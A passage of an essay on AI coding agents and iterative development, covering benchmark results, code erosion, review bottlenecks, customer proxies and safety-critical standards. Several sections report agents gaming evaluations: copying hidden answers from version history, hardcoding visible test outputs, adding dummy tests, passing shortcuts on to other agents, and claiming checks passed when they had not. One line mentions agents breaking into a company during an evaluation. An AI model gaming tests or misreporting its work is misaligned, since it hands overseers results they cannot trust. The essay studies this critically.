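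The newest models seem to do this less. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to judge whether agents had earned their passes on several benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair and extension tasks, they looked for passed tasks in which the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation, often by finding the reference solution in the project's version history:

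| Developer | Older model | Mid-2026 model | Latest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The models didn't all work under the same conditions, and Luo and colleagues present the rates only as descriptions. Anthropic's rate fell partly because Fable 5.1 no longer passed some tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

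METR had warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. An agent that reads a project's history leaves commands in the record, so a real decline seems more likely for this shortcut. The figures are weak evidence about code that an agent has fitted to visible tests without saying so.

The decline may not extend to every developer's models either. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from 20 difficult tasks and found that nearly every model tested still searched for them. Models usually tried honestly first and started searching when they stalled. Some of the actions Gui counts as cheating, such as listing the installed libraries, could be part of an honest repair. But if stalled work does lead to shortcuts, repeatedly sending an agent back to a job it can't do may make gaming more likely.

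### Gaming that earned nothing

Strong checks can at least stop gamed work from being accepted. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 jobs that the researchers estimated would each take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. In most jobs, the agent could use visible tests while it worked, but stricter hidden checks decided the result. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had other agents look for ways to cheat and closed the gaps this revealed.

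Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, and on 15 of the 20 tasks. In 132 runs, the final submission contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks, and none of these submissions earned credit. The rate of such submissions ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to zero for MiniMax M2.7, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.5%.

Some of the attempts came after a lot of honest work. More than 500 steps into a run, one agent stopped adding language features to its compiler and began outputting the results that the visible tests expected. Another agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, and decided after about 25 steps that the job was infeasible. Passing required at least 3,000 successful tests, so it made the build process add 3,005 dummy tests.

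Desai and colleagues could count only the exploits they recognised, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. If an agent fitted its code to the visible tests without leaving a trace, and the code also passed the hidden checks, the run would look like a legitimate success.

The experiment also shows that blocking an exploit is different from correcting it. The agent with 3,005 dummy tests received no credit, but nobody got a working version of Kubernetes either. To get one, someone would have had to tell the agent what was wrong and send it back to a job it had already judged infeasible.

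### When another round helps

Another round of work on the invoice tool can be useful if the bookkeeper has a hand-matched list of twenty March transfers that the agent hasn't seen. If the tool gets five of them wrong, the bookkeeper should describe the kind of mistake without sharing the list, because an agent that has the list can pass by writing a special case for each transfer. The agent learns something about March even from a description, so the next version needs to be checked on April's transfers.

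A sample of twenty transfers will almost certainly expose a rule that is wrong a quarter of the time. If only 2% of bookings are wrong, though, the sample will miss every mistake about two times in three. Catching rare faults requires a larger sample or rules that apply to every payment.

The owner should also compare versions by the hand-matched results, even if that means returning to one with a lower match rate. If honest work can't get beyond 93%, the owner should lower the 95% target, because insisting on it only encourages a shortcut.

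Adding more automatic checks may help less than it seems to, because similar judges can share blind spots. Jarmak adds that averaging several scores just gives the agent one more number to raise. Replacing a faulty check also needs care. When Luo and colleagues blocked one route to hidden answers, agents could sometimes reach them by another, so the researchers tested each repair with fresh attempts.

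The third premise therefore holds only when the agent keeps getting information it hasn't already fitted its work to. The failure reports in FeatureLoop provided such information because they came from checks the agents never saw. A fixed match rate or visible test suite provides it only until the agent passes for the wrong reasons. Loose specifications make the problem worse, because an agent with few stated requirements to judge the result by relies on whatever it can measure. Speed doesn't help, since an agent can run a hundred rounds against the match rate before the bookkeeper has checked a single transfer.

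## Whether rework stays cheap as increments build up

Suppose the bookkeeper first checks some transfers after three months and finds that the tool has been treating every transfer as payment for one invoice. An agent corrects the matching rule within minutes, but by then other code may depend on the wrong guess, the firm may have stored data in a format that assumes it, people may have adapted to it, and it may have caused actions outside the program. These effects could remain after the repair, contrary to the fourth premise of the cheap-rework argument, which is that early mistakes leave little behind once corrected.

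### After the matching rule is right

The list of debtors, the reminder letters and the monthly summary were all built for one invoice number per payment, so the agent has to change them too. Agents do this kind of rework quickly, and good tests will reveal most of the places they miss.

The ledger takes longer to correct. It contains about 600 payments in the old format, and the agent can reconstruct most of them from the bank statements. But the bookkeeper has made some corrections by hand. For example, a combined transfer had paid two invoices, but one of them, for £650, still showed as unpaid. The bookkeeper closed it by entering a £650 payment that never arrived. Once the corrected tool books the transfer to both invoices, the client appears to have overpaid by £650. Somebody has to find and remove every such entry.

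The bookkeeper has also learned to ignore overdue notices for clients who combine payments, because those notices were usually wrong. The notices are now right, but the bookkeeper may keep ignoring them. Such habits can form around any version that people use, including a prototype that nobody meant to keep.

Finally, some reminders have reached clients who had already paid. The agent can correct the ledger, but the firm still has to apologise and may lose a client. According to METR, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and rework could not undo that either.

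### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that has built assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

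GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the original study, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 16.3% on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, only three more checkpoints.

The scores are low partly because the conditions are strict. Agents never see the tests, only a description and some examples. They start each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so they have to infer past decisions from the code. To pass a checkpoint, the program must pass every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints. The benchmark's lead author, Orlanski, describes a program that passed 554 of 557 tests at its last checkpoint, which still counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only behaviour the specification mentions or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

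The benchmark also measures "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function *f* has a cyclomatic complexity, CC(*f*), which counts the independent paths through it and rises with every added branch. SLOC(*f*) is its number of lines of code. The formula combines the two into a "mass":

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions:

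Erosion = Σ mass(*f*) for CC(*f*) > 10 ÷ Σ mass(*f*) for all *f*

Suppose the invoice tool has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and eight functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 160, and the small ones have a mass of 20 each, or 160 in total. Erosion is therefore 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the average cost per checkpoint grew 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 public Python projects. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this comparison is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a developer's commit may change only a few lines.

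When the researchers told three OpenAI models which bad habits to avoid, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. The code started out better but generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. The instructions also raised costs and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints passed.

### Untidy code or undetected mistakes

The benchmark's figures give little sign that high erosion is expensive. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). Program length predicted cost much better (0.50). Much of the rise in cost may therefore come from having more code to read, which would happen with well-organised code too.

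*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested what happens when erosion nearly disappears. Whenever an agent changed code, a program listed the changed functions that had become too complex. On SlopCodeBench, erosion in three of the four models fell from between 0.43 and 0.70 with only a general reminder to below 0.01 with the lists.

Much of this reduction seems to have come from splitting large functions into small ones. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained. Combining the lists with reports of untested lines did not detectably change the share of hidden tests passed. The researchers expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, which is plausible but untested.

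*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared untidy code with inherited mistakes more directly. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real Python projects. For each later change, an agent worked once from the developers' earlier code and once from its own. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. When the program also had to pass all earlier tests, the gap was 14 points.

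Most of this disadvantage came from mistakes that were already in the code. Two-thirds of the agents' starting programs failed tests from earlier changes, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on those programs ended with every test passing. In one case, an agent reused its own faulty logic in the next task and failed, though it had solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. But when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did as well with their own code as with the developers'.

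This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, since it suggests that agents can build on their own code without a penalty if the code is correct. However, the typical project had under 2,000 lines and the typical change affected 17 lines, so three changes may be too few for bad structure to matter. The agents also could not see the tests, and nobody told them about the failures, so they had less chance to correct their mistakes than an agent whose customer finds and reports them.

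Agents rarely find such mistakes on their own. In Wang and colleagues' FeatureArc experiment, agents overlooked the earlier error about 95% of the time after a failed stage. They delivered the requested new behaviour at 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Hard features probably cause failures at several stages, so the inherited error doesn't explain the whole difference. Agents can also break features that worked before, as some did in FeatureLoop.

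*ChainSWE* (2026) attributes 48% of failures on later bugs to errors accumulated from earlier repairs, because the agents fixed the same bugs when they started from clean code. That figure probably overstates the effect, since an agent can fail on one attempt and succeed on another by chance.

### Real projects and requests to tidy up

Evidence from working projects is mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up only temporarily, while their code became more complex and stayed that way. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that adopting agents was followed by a 52.7% rise in complexity in projects with few structured AI practices and a 26.7% rise in projects with more. The two groups may differ in other ways, so written instructions for agents may not explain the smaller rise.

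*Echoes of AI* (2025), however, describes a randomised trial in which developers extended programs by hand. It found no clear difference in how quickly they extended code written with an AI assistant and code written without one. Those assistants were less independent than current agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that machine-written code is harder to change.

If the code becomes a burden, simply asking an agent to clean it up may not help. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents repeatedly asked to restructure code mostly made ordinary edits. Only 7% to 21% of the outcomes were recognised restructuring operations, such as renaming or moving a function. The agents added more code than they removed and sometimes undid their earlier changes.

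### Shortcuts that other agents copy

An early shortcut can also survive because later agents use the code as an example. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models with a weak automatic check until they learned to pass it without solving the task. Other models then saw some of the resulting programs before writing solutions to different tasks. After seeing ten from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a shortcut in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 used a shortcut on about a quarter of the tasks where its first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback.

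The researchers also passed programs along a chain of agents, each of which saw only what the previous one had submitted. Over the full set of tasks, correct solutions generally diluted the shortcuts. On hard tasks, the shortcuts persisted in several chains after the original agent had left. In one set of chains they became more common, and the code gained more persuasive justifications for them.

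Hu and colleagues derive a simple condition for such growth. While shortcuts are rare, each handover multiplies their share of the passing programs by about:

R = *k*θ ÷ *u*

*k* is the number of example programs, θ is the chance that an agent adopts the shortcut when exactly one example contains it, and *u* is the chance that an agent solves the task when no example contains it. With five examples and a 10% chance of adoption, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks without the shortcut, so the shortcut dies out. If they solve 25%, R is 2 and the shortcut's share doubles at each handover.

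The experiment began with models that had learned to cheat, and it passed on programs with the shortcuts still in them. It shows that shortcuts can spread, but it didn't measure how often they do in ordinary projects. In the invoice tool, an agent adding refunds might find the oldest-invoice rule, with a comment calling it the firm's policy, and copy it. Correcting the original rule would then leave a copy in the refund code.

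Code review reduced the number of shortcuts that reached the final result. But even the strictest reviewing agents rejected some honest solutions, and most reviewers accepted more shortcuts when told the program had passed the automatic check.

### Discarding the code and starting again

People who think rework stays easy can reply that nobody needs to repair old code. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) defends an idea much like the spec-as-source approach described earlier, in which an agent generates a new program when the specification changes instead of patching the old one. This would remove assumptions buried in the old code. It would also remove copied shortcuts, provided that the new agent doesn't use the old program as an example. But the specification must be right, because its errors reappear in every version generated from it, as *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026)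 points out.

Regeneration works well if the firm has an independent check and no stored data, and if no people or programs depend on the old version. Without an independent check, regeneration may fix a known mistake but introduce several that the firm doesn't know about.

If the old program stored data, the new one has to read them or somebody has to convert them. Jarmak therefore wants the specification for a restart to include the compatibility requirements and the order of the migration steps. Other programs also limit what a rebuild can change. If the firm's accountant imports a file from the invoice tool every month, a new version that renames one column can break the import even though every payment is correct.

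Orlanski gives an example where restarting makes sense. In one benchmark problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a type of input at the third checkpoint. It passed seven fewer tests than its rival there, and the gap was the same two checkpoints later. He judges that restarting from the second checkpoint would take less work than untangling everything built since, though he gives no measurements of either. The benchmark program had no real customers or records to preserve, and its tests showed which version to go back to.

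The firm can also regenerate only part of a program. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption to the code that depends on it. When a developer changes an assumption, the tool regenerates only that code. The matching rule is a good candidate for this because it takes bank transfers and open invoices and returns a list of matches that the bookkeeper can check. Regenerating the rule still won't correct the ledger or recall a letter.

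### How long a mistake stays cheap

The fourth premise holds for code that has good tests and no stored data, users or outside effects. For software in regular use, it holds only if somebody finds the mistake early. The later they find it, the smaller the share of the cost that depends on the agent's speed. In the earlier model of asking now or fixing later, deferring a £100 question stops paying off once each correction costs more than about £219, which is perhaps a day of the bookkeeper's time, even with a 99% chance of noticing a wrong guess.

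The firm can keep mistakes easy to fix for longer by storing the original bank files and recording manual corrections separately from payments. An agent can then rebuild the ledger without losing the bookkeeper's work or counting a workaround as money received. For letters, the only comparable protection is to check the match before sending the reminder.

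## Customers, product owners and their stand-ins

The bookkeeper, who knows how each client pays, should check a match before a reminder goes out. The fifth premise of the cheap-rework argument is that someone with this kind of knowledge looks at the work often enough. Human teams already had trouble getting enough of a customer's time when an increment took two weeks, and agents can finish several increments in an hour.

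### A customer in the room

In Extreme Programming, a full-time customer sits with the programmers, answers their questions within minutes, and judges whether each feature is right. Scrum gives much of this work to a product owner, who decides on behalf of the customers what the team builds next. Both methods rely on someone nearby to supply what brief documents leave out.

For *The XP Customer Team*, Martin, Biddle and Noble (2009) interviewed 66 people on eleven Extreme Programming projects and asked who the customer was. On every project a team did the job, in up to ten different roles, though many readers of Beck had assumed the customer was one person. A "negotiator" got everyone with a stake in the software to agree and gave the programmers a single answer. "Diplomats" represented a business unit or a country. Others handled administration, wrote tests or dealt with the firm's technical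 departments.

One project had nobody to deal with those departments, and technical integration took up about half of the customer's time. The customer said, "We probably needed about three of me." On another project, a department freed half of a representative's working week, but the project needed her full time. She worked longer hours and still couldn't keep up with her other duties.

The researchers also concluded that customers mostly had to negotiate what the team should build, rather than knowing it in advance. At one company, the negotiator had to reconcile executives, sales staff, marketing, support, an architect, and existing and potential clients, and had to start again whenever new information changed the plan. A customer in the room can't answer a question in minutes if several people have to agree on the answer first, and using a faster agent doesn't shorten that negotiation.

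According to Martin's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, teams agreed that having an on-site customer was a drastic improvement on working from documents. But the customers were under constant pressure and worked such long hours that the arrangement appeared unsustainable. *XP customer practices* (2009), which Martin co-wrote, describes eight practices that successful teams used to ease the strain, such as having customers work in pairs. One is called "Big Picture Up Front", which suggests that even these teams wanted some planning before they started.

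Other teams had too little involvement from their customers. Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011), in *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, studied 30 practitioners at 16 organisations in New Zealand and India over three years. This lack of involvement was one of the teams' biggest challenges, and they developed ways to keep using agile methods despite it. Development teams have an interest in blaming absent customers, but the customers in the first study also said they were short of time.

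### What a proxy can and can't supply

When the customer isn't available, a team can use a customer proxy, someone who answers on the customer's behalf. O'Reilly's *An All-Too-Common Problem* recommends someone who has used the customer's products or worked in the same business. On the Extreme Programming projects, the proxy was often an experienced tester or analyst who already kept track of the requests. When the customer was away, programmers asked this person whether a feature was finished.

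A good proxy is available and can set priorities once someone has explained what matters to the customer. But a proxy can't supply facts the customer has never mentioned to anyone. If the firm hired an accountant as a proxy for the bookkeeper, the accountant would probably know that clients sometimes pay two invoices at once. The accountant wouldn't know which clients do it, or that the bookkeeper has been closing some invoices with invented payments. Trying out a prototype wouldn't bring these facts to mind, because the accountant never knew them.

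A proxy may also lack the authority to accept the work. In one of the projects that Martin and colleagues studied, a manager chose a junior member of the operations department for the steering group because he was available. The department later vetoed the launch. The manager realised afterwards that the junior member had lacked the authority to make the necessary decisions.

In *Rabu Workflow*, Shore describes something similar as typical. Overworked product owners split their time between several teams and relay questions to the people who can decide, which leads to delays and defects. He writes that many established agile teams are short of customers, not programmers. Shore and Warden warn that daily involvement can give customers tunnel vision, which can make them poor judges.

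Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, said that a single on-site customer seems to work only in the simplest situations. The invoice tool is about as simple as business software gets, and the bookkeeper can judge most of it alone. But the bookkeeper probably can't decide how long to wait before sending a reminder that might annoy a good client, so the owner has to.

### Five verdicts an hour

Suppose the bookkeeper does nothing except judge increments and takes 12 minutes over each on average, which makes five an hour. Several agents work on the tool and don't wait for verdicts before continuing. The simplest queueing model assumes that increments arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that judging times vary at random (with an exponential distribution) and that the bookkeeper takes the increments in order. If λ increments arrive per hour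 and the bookkeeper can judge μ, the long-run average time from an increment's arrival to its verdict is:

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ), provided that λ is less than μ

| Increments arriving per hour | Average time to a verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 1 hour |
| 4.5 | 2 hours |
| 4.9 | 10 hours |
| 6 | Grows without limit |

When increments arrive at four an hour, each spends an average of 48 minutes waiting and 12 minutes being judged. They wait because arrival and judging times vary randomly. If an increment arrived exactly every 15 minutes and each took exactly 12 minutes to judge, none would have to wait. At six an hour, even perfectly regular timing wouldn't prevent a backlog. It grows by about one increment an hour, so a 40-hour week ends with 40 or more unjudged.

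Delay also increases the rework a mistake can cause. If agents deliver four increments an hour and feedback on each takes an hour to arrive, they will finish four more, on average, before the feedback on the first arrives, and all four may build on a wrong guess in the first.

An agent that works alone for one person often stops after each increment and waits for a reply, so no backlog can form. But a faster agent then saves little time. If the agent builds for three minutes and the person reviews the result for 12, each round takes 15 minutes, and an agent three times as fast would shorten it only to 13.

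A firm that receives six increments an hour has to change something:

| Response | Average time to a verdict | What the firm gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger increments: three an hour, each twice the size | Stays finite only if judging one takes less than 20 minutes | Early warning, because agents build more on a wrong guess before anyone sees it |
| Partial reading: 6 minutes each | 15 minutes | Mistakes that only a full check would reveal |
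| Delegated review: a second judge who is equally fast | 19 minutes | The bookkeeper's knowledge on about half of the increments |
| Slower agents: four increments an hour | 1 hour | Two increments an hour |

Slowing the agents reduces the number of judged increments by less than it seems to. The agents produce two fewer increments an hour, but the bookkeeper could never judge more than five an hour, so only one of those two would have been judged. The other would have joined the backlog. Slowing down is also the only one of the four responses that changes neither the bookkeeper's judgement nor the size of the increments.

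Partial reading may be the most tempting option, since nobody has to decide on it or pay for it. Many developers already skim the specifications their agents write. It is also the fastest option in the table, but the queueing model leaves out missed mistakes. In the earlier model of asking now or fixing later, those mistakes made up most of the loss from deferring a question.

### A company that doubled its output

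*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when people have to judge much more work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main program.

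The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with enough activity to analyse, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

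Reviewing didn't keep pace:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company thus ended up with larger increments, less thorough reading and delegated review, though people may not have chosen larger pull requests to save reviewers' time.

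Few of these code reviewers were probably the customers who wanted the code, so the study shows how quickly human attention can run short but doesn't measure how often customers looked at the results. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, so its output may have grown faster than that of most companies.

The evidence from public projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Some of the other changes probably involved AI that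 left no trace, which would help explain why both figures fell.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI tool were closed without explicit review. In contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's own. Projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for an agent's changes to tests (69%) than for its bug fixes (25%), so they may have been saving their attention for riskier changes. A shortage of reviewers evidently doesn't have to lead to unreviewed code. But these rates only show whether a review took place, and at He and colleagues' company the remaining reviews also became thinner.

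### Why few reverts prove little

Despite the thinner reviews, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They call the share of pull requests that developers merged "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

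Developers usually revert a change because it visibly breaks something. If clients complained about the invoice tool's daily reminders, the firm would add the missing waiting period in a new pull request without reverting the reminders. If no clients complained, there would be no record of the mistake.

The merge rate has a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them closely will merge plenty of wrong ones, so the rate can stay steady even as standards fall. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, by 2.6 times against 1.8, but the records don't show whether these fixed new mistakes or old ones. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also had no data on whether users wanted the features, the subject of the fifth premise.

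### Language models in the customer's chair

If people are too slow, a firm might have a language model play the customer. Researchers already do this to test coding agents, as in FeatureLoop. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also gives its simulated users jobs, skills and working conditions. One is a shop owner who can't install software, and another is a manager who cares only about outcomes. The main test has 100 existing programming tasks with 186 added requirements that suit these users. The agent must solve the original task and satisfy the simulated user.

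GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 48%. Real customers would recognise some of the failures. The manager asked one agent to list what a user could do in each situation and what they would see. The agent said its checks had passed but didn't provide the list. Another agent was supposed to show the shop owner that a data import could be undone, but it rehearsed the recovery on a different file from the one the owner had named.

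When the researchers removed the added requirements and the steps for checking them, the success rate of one model, GPT-6 Luna, rose from 19% to 45%. This difference probably overstates how much harder such users make the work in general, because the researchers had looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but failed once they added a user. Telling the agent all the added requirements at the start, instead of one by one, made almost no difference (20% success).

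That result doesn't show that early versions are useless for finding out what people want. The researchers fixed every requirement and acceptance criterion in advance, and a control program stops the simulated user from adding more. This makes sense in a benchmark, which has to judge every agent by the same standard, but it leaves out much of what a real customer contributes.

Simulated users can waste an agent's time as well. In one session, an agent had finished a repair and its tests had passed, but the simulated user's view of the project showed no changes. The simulated user asked for new evidence three times, and the agent kept inspecting the same unchanged files. A person might have opened the program and seen that it worked.

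GPT-6 Luna both played the users and judged whether the agents had satisfied them, and the researchers write that human satisfaction needs separate validation. They point to SimulatorArena, which examines whether simulated users behave and rate assistants as people do, and Eval4Sim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones. Such comparisons can show that a simulated user is realistic in general, but a realistic simulated bookkeeper may still give a plausible answer that is wrong about a particular firm's clients.

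### What a stand-in has to go on

Suppose 100 firms send an agent the same request, "Match bank payments to open invoices", and at 30 of them clients sometimes pay several invoices with a single payment. A language model that has only the request can't tell the firms apart. If the agent asks it whether clients combine payments, its best answer is "no", which is wrong for 30 firms. An agent that guessed "no" without asking would be wrong for the same 30. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that processing a message can't add information about the person who sent it.

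The stand-in can still be useful. It may find a contradiction between the request and the program, just as a model in a new conversation caught more planted faults than the agent that had built the service. It may also know that combined payments are common in other businesses and raise a good question for the bookkeeper, though it can't answer that question itself.

A stand-in is more informative if it has evidence that the building agent didn't use. With last year's bank statements and invoices, it could find the £1,050 transfer and distinguish this firm from the other 70. With the bookkeeper's emails, it might learn which clients pay quarterly. The improvement comes from the records, which the building agent could also have read. Neither the stand-in nor the agent can find what nobody wrote down, and neither has the authority to accept the tool for the firm.

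A stand-in also shortens the queue less than one might hope, because someone who knows the firm must still judge each increment at least once, unless the owner decides that this isn't necessary. If the stand-in sends faulty increments back for repair, it can save the bookkeeper from having to review the same increment twice.

### Whether somebody looks often enough

A fast agent does not make the fifth premise true. The premise can hold for the invoice tool, where one person knows most of what matters, if the agent waits for that person's verdicts. In larger organisations it was often false before agents existed, and the evidence from code review suggests that people now have more output to review and about as much attention to give it as before. A customer who has time to review every increment can safely leave more unspecified than one who sees the software once a quarter.

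How often the bookkeeper needs to review the agent's work depends on what an unreviewed change can do. A badly sorted list can wait a month for review, but a new reminder rule can annoy twenty clients on its first morning. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. If the bookkeeper can spare two hours a week, that is enough for ten reviews. The owner could reserve them for changes to matching and reminders, let the agent choose the layout, and keep any new reminder rule switched off until the bookkeeper has tried it.

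## Safety-critical standards and their agile adaptations

The firm can leave a new reminder rule switched off until the bookkeeper has tried it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices can't wait for customers to notice a mistake, because it may kill someone. They follow safety standards that set out the evidence they need before anybody uses the software. These standards require manufacturers to have requirements for everything in a released version, but leave them fairly free to choose how they arrive at those requirements. The standards therefore don't rule out iterative discovery, although engineers often say that they do so by imposing a waterfall process.

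### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, published in December 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts it, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also allows a manufacturer to use another method if EASA approves it as equally safe.

How much evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what could happen if the software fails. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers choose the level in a safety assessment of the whole system. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, this assessment comes before anyone applies the standard.

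DO-178C has two layers of requirements. High-level requirements describe how the software must behave at its boundary with the rest of the system, much like Jackson's specification. Low-level requirements add enough detail for programmers to write code directly from them, as a certification specialist explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

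Developers also have to maintain traceability between requirements, code and tests. An inspector can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Tracing code back to requirements exposes functions that nobody asked for, which could surprise a pilot in an emergency. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* notes that the links must reach the source code at levels A to C, but only the high-level requirements at level D.

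Levels A to C also require structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code runs during the tests. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so code that never runs usually means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. The weakest form of coverage requires only that every statement run. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a pump must stop when a bubble is too large or the door is open, three tests are enough: one with neither condition true and one with each condition true alone. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

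Finally, DO-178C calls for independent verification, and more of it at higher levels. Someone other than an item's developer has to check the item, though a tool may do an equivalent check.

IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for road vehicles also require more work where the danger is greater. IEC 62304 has three classes, based mainly on how badly a failure could injure someone. ISO 26262 has four safety levels, which also depend on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. A is the strictest level in DO-178C but the least strict in the other two.

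### One requirement of an infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. A real one would come under IEC 62304, but this invented example uses DO-178C's two layers of requirements to show the full chain:

| Link in the chain | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Air in the tube enters the vein and blocks a blood vessel |
| Safety requirement | The pump must not deliver an air bubble larger than 50 microlitres |
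| High-level requirement | When a bubble at the air sensor exceeds 50 microlitres, the software stops the motor and sounds the alarm |
| Low-level requirement | Every 10 milliseconds, if the sensor detects air, add the volume pumped since the last reading to a total. If it detects liquid, reset the total to zero. If the total exceeds 50 microlitres, send the stop and alarm commands |
| Code | A function with the number of the low-level requirement in a comment |
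| Test | At 360 millilitres an hour, simulate 51 readings of air in a row. The motor must still run after the 50th and stop after the 51st |
| Independent check | A second engineer reviews the requirements, the code and the test, and looks for code that the tests never run |

At that speed the pump moves one microlitre between readings, so the total passes the limit at the 51st. The chain also depends on a fact about the environment, that the sensor sits far enough from the patient for the motor to stop before the air arrives.

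Suppose a programmer adds a function that restarts the pump once a bubble has passed. An inspector who follows the links upward from this code will find no requirement for it, and the coverage analysis will probably show that it never ran.

The chain can be complete and still contain a mistake. If foam passes the sensor, the sensor might read 40 microlitres of air, a droplet of liquid, and another 40 microlitres of air. The droplet resets the total, so the pump delivers 80 microlitres of air without stopping. The code, the test and both layers of requirements are consistent, but whoever wrote the safety requirement wrongly assumed that air arrives in single bubbles. To find the mistake, somebody has to know about foam or see it in a trial.

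### Whether the standards impose the waterfall

Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen write in *Safety standards and Scrum* (2013) that all these standards assume a plan-driven process, meaning the waterfall or the V-model, in which each stage of specification has a matching stage of testing. But according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024), DO-178C neither prescribes nor bans any life cycle. This information paper is not official guidance, but the forum is a user group of the two organisations that publish the standard.

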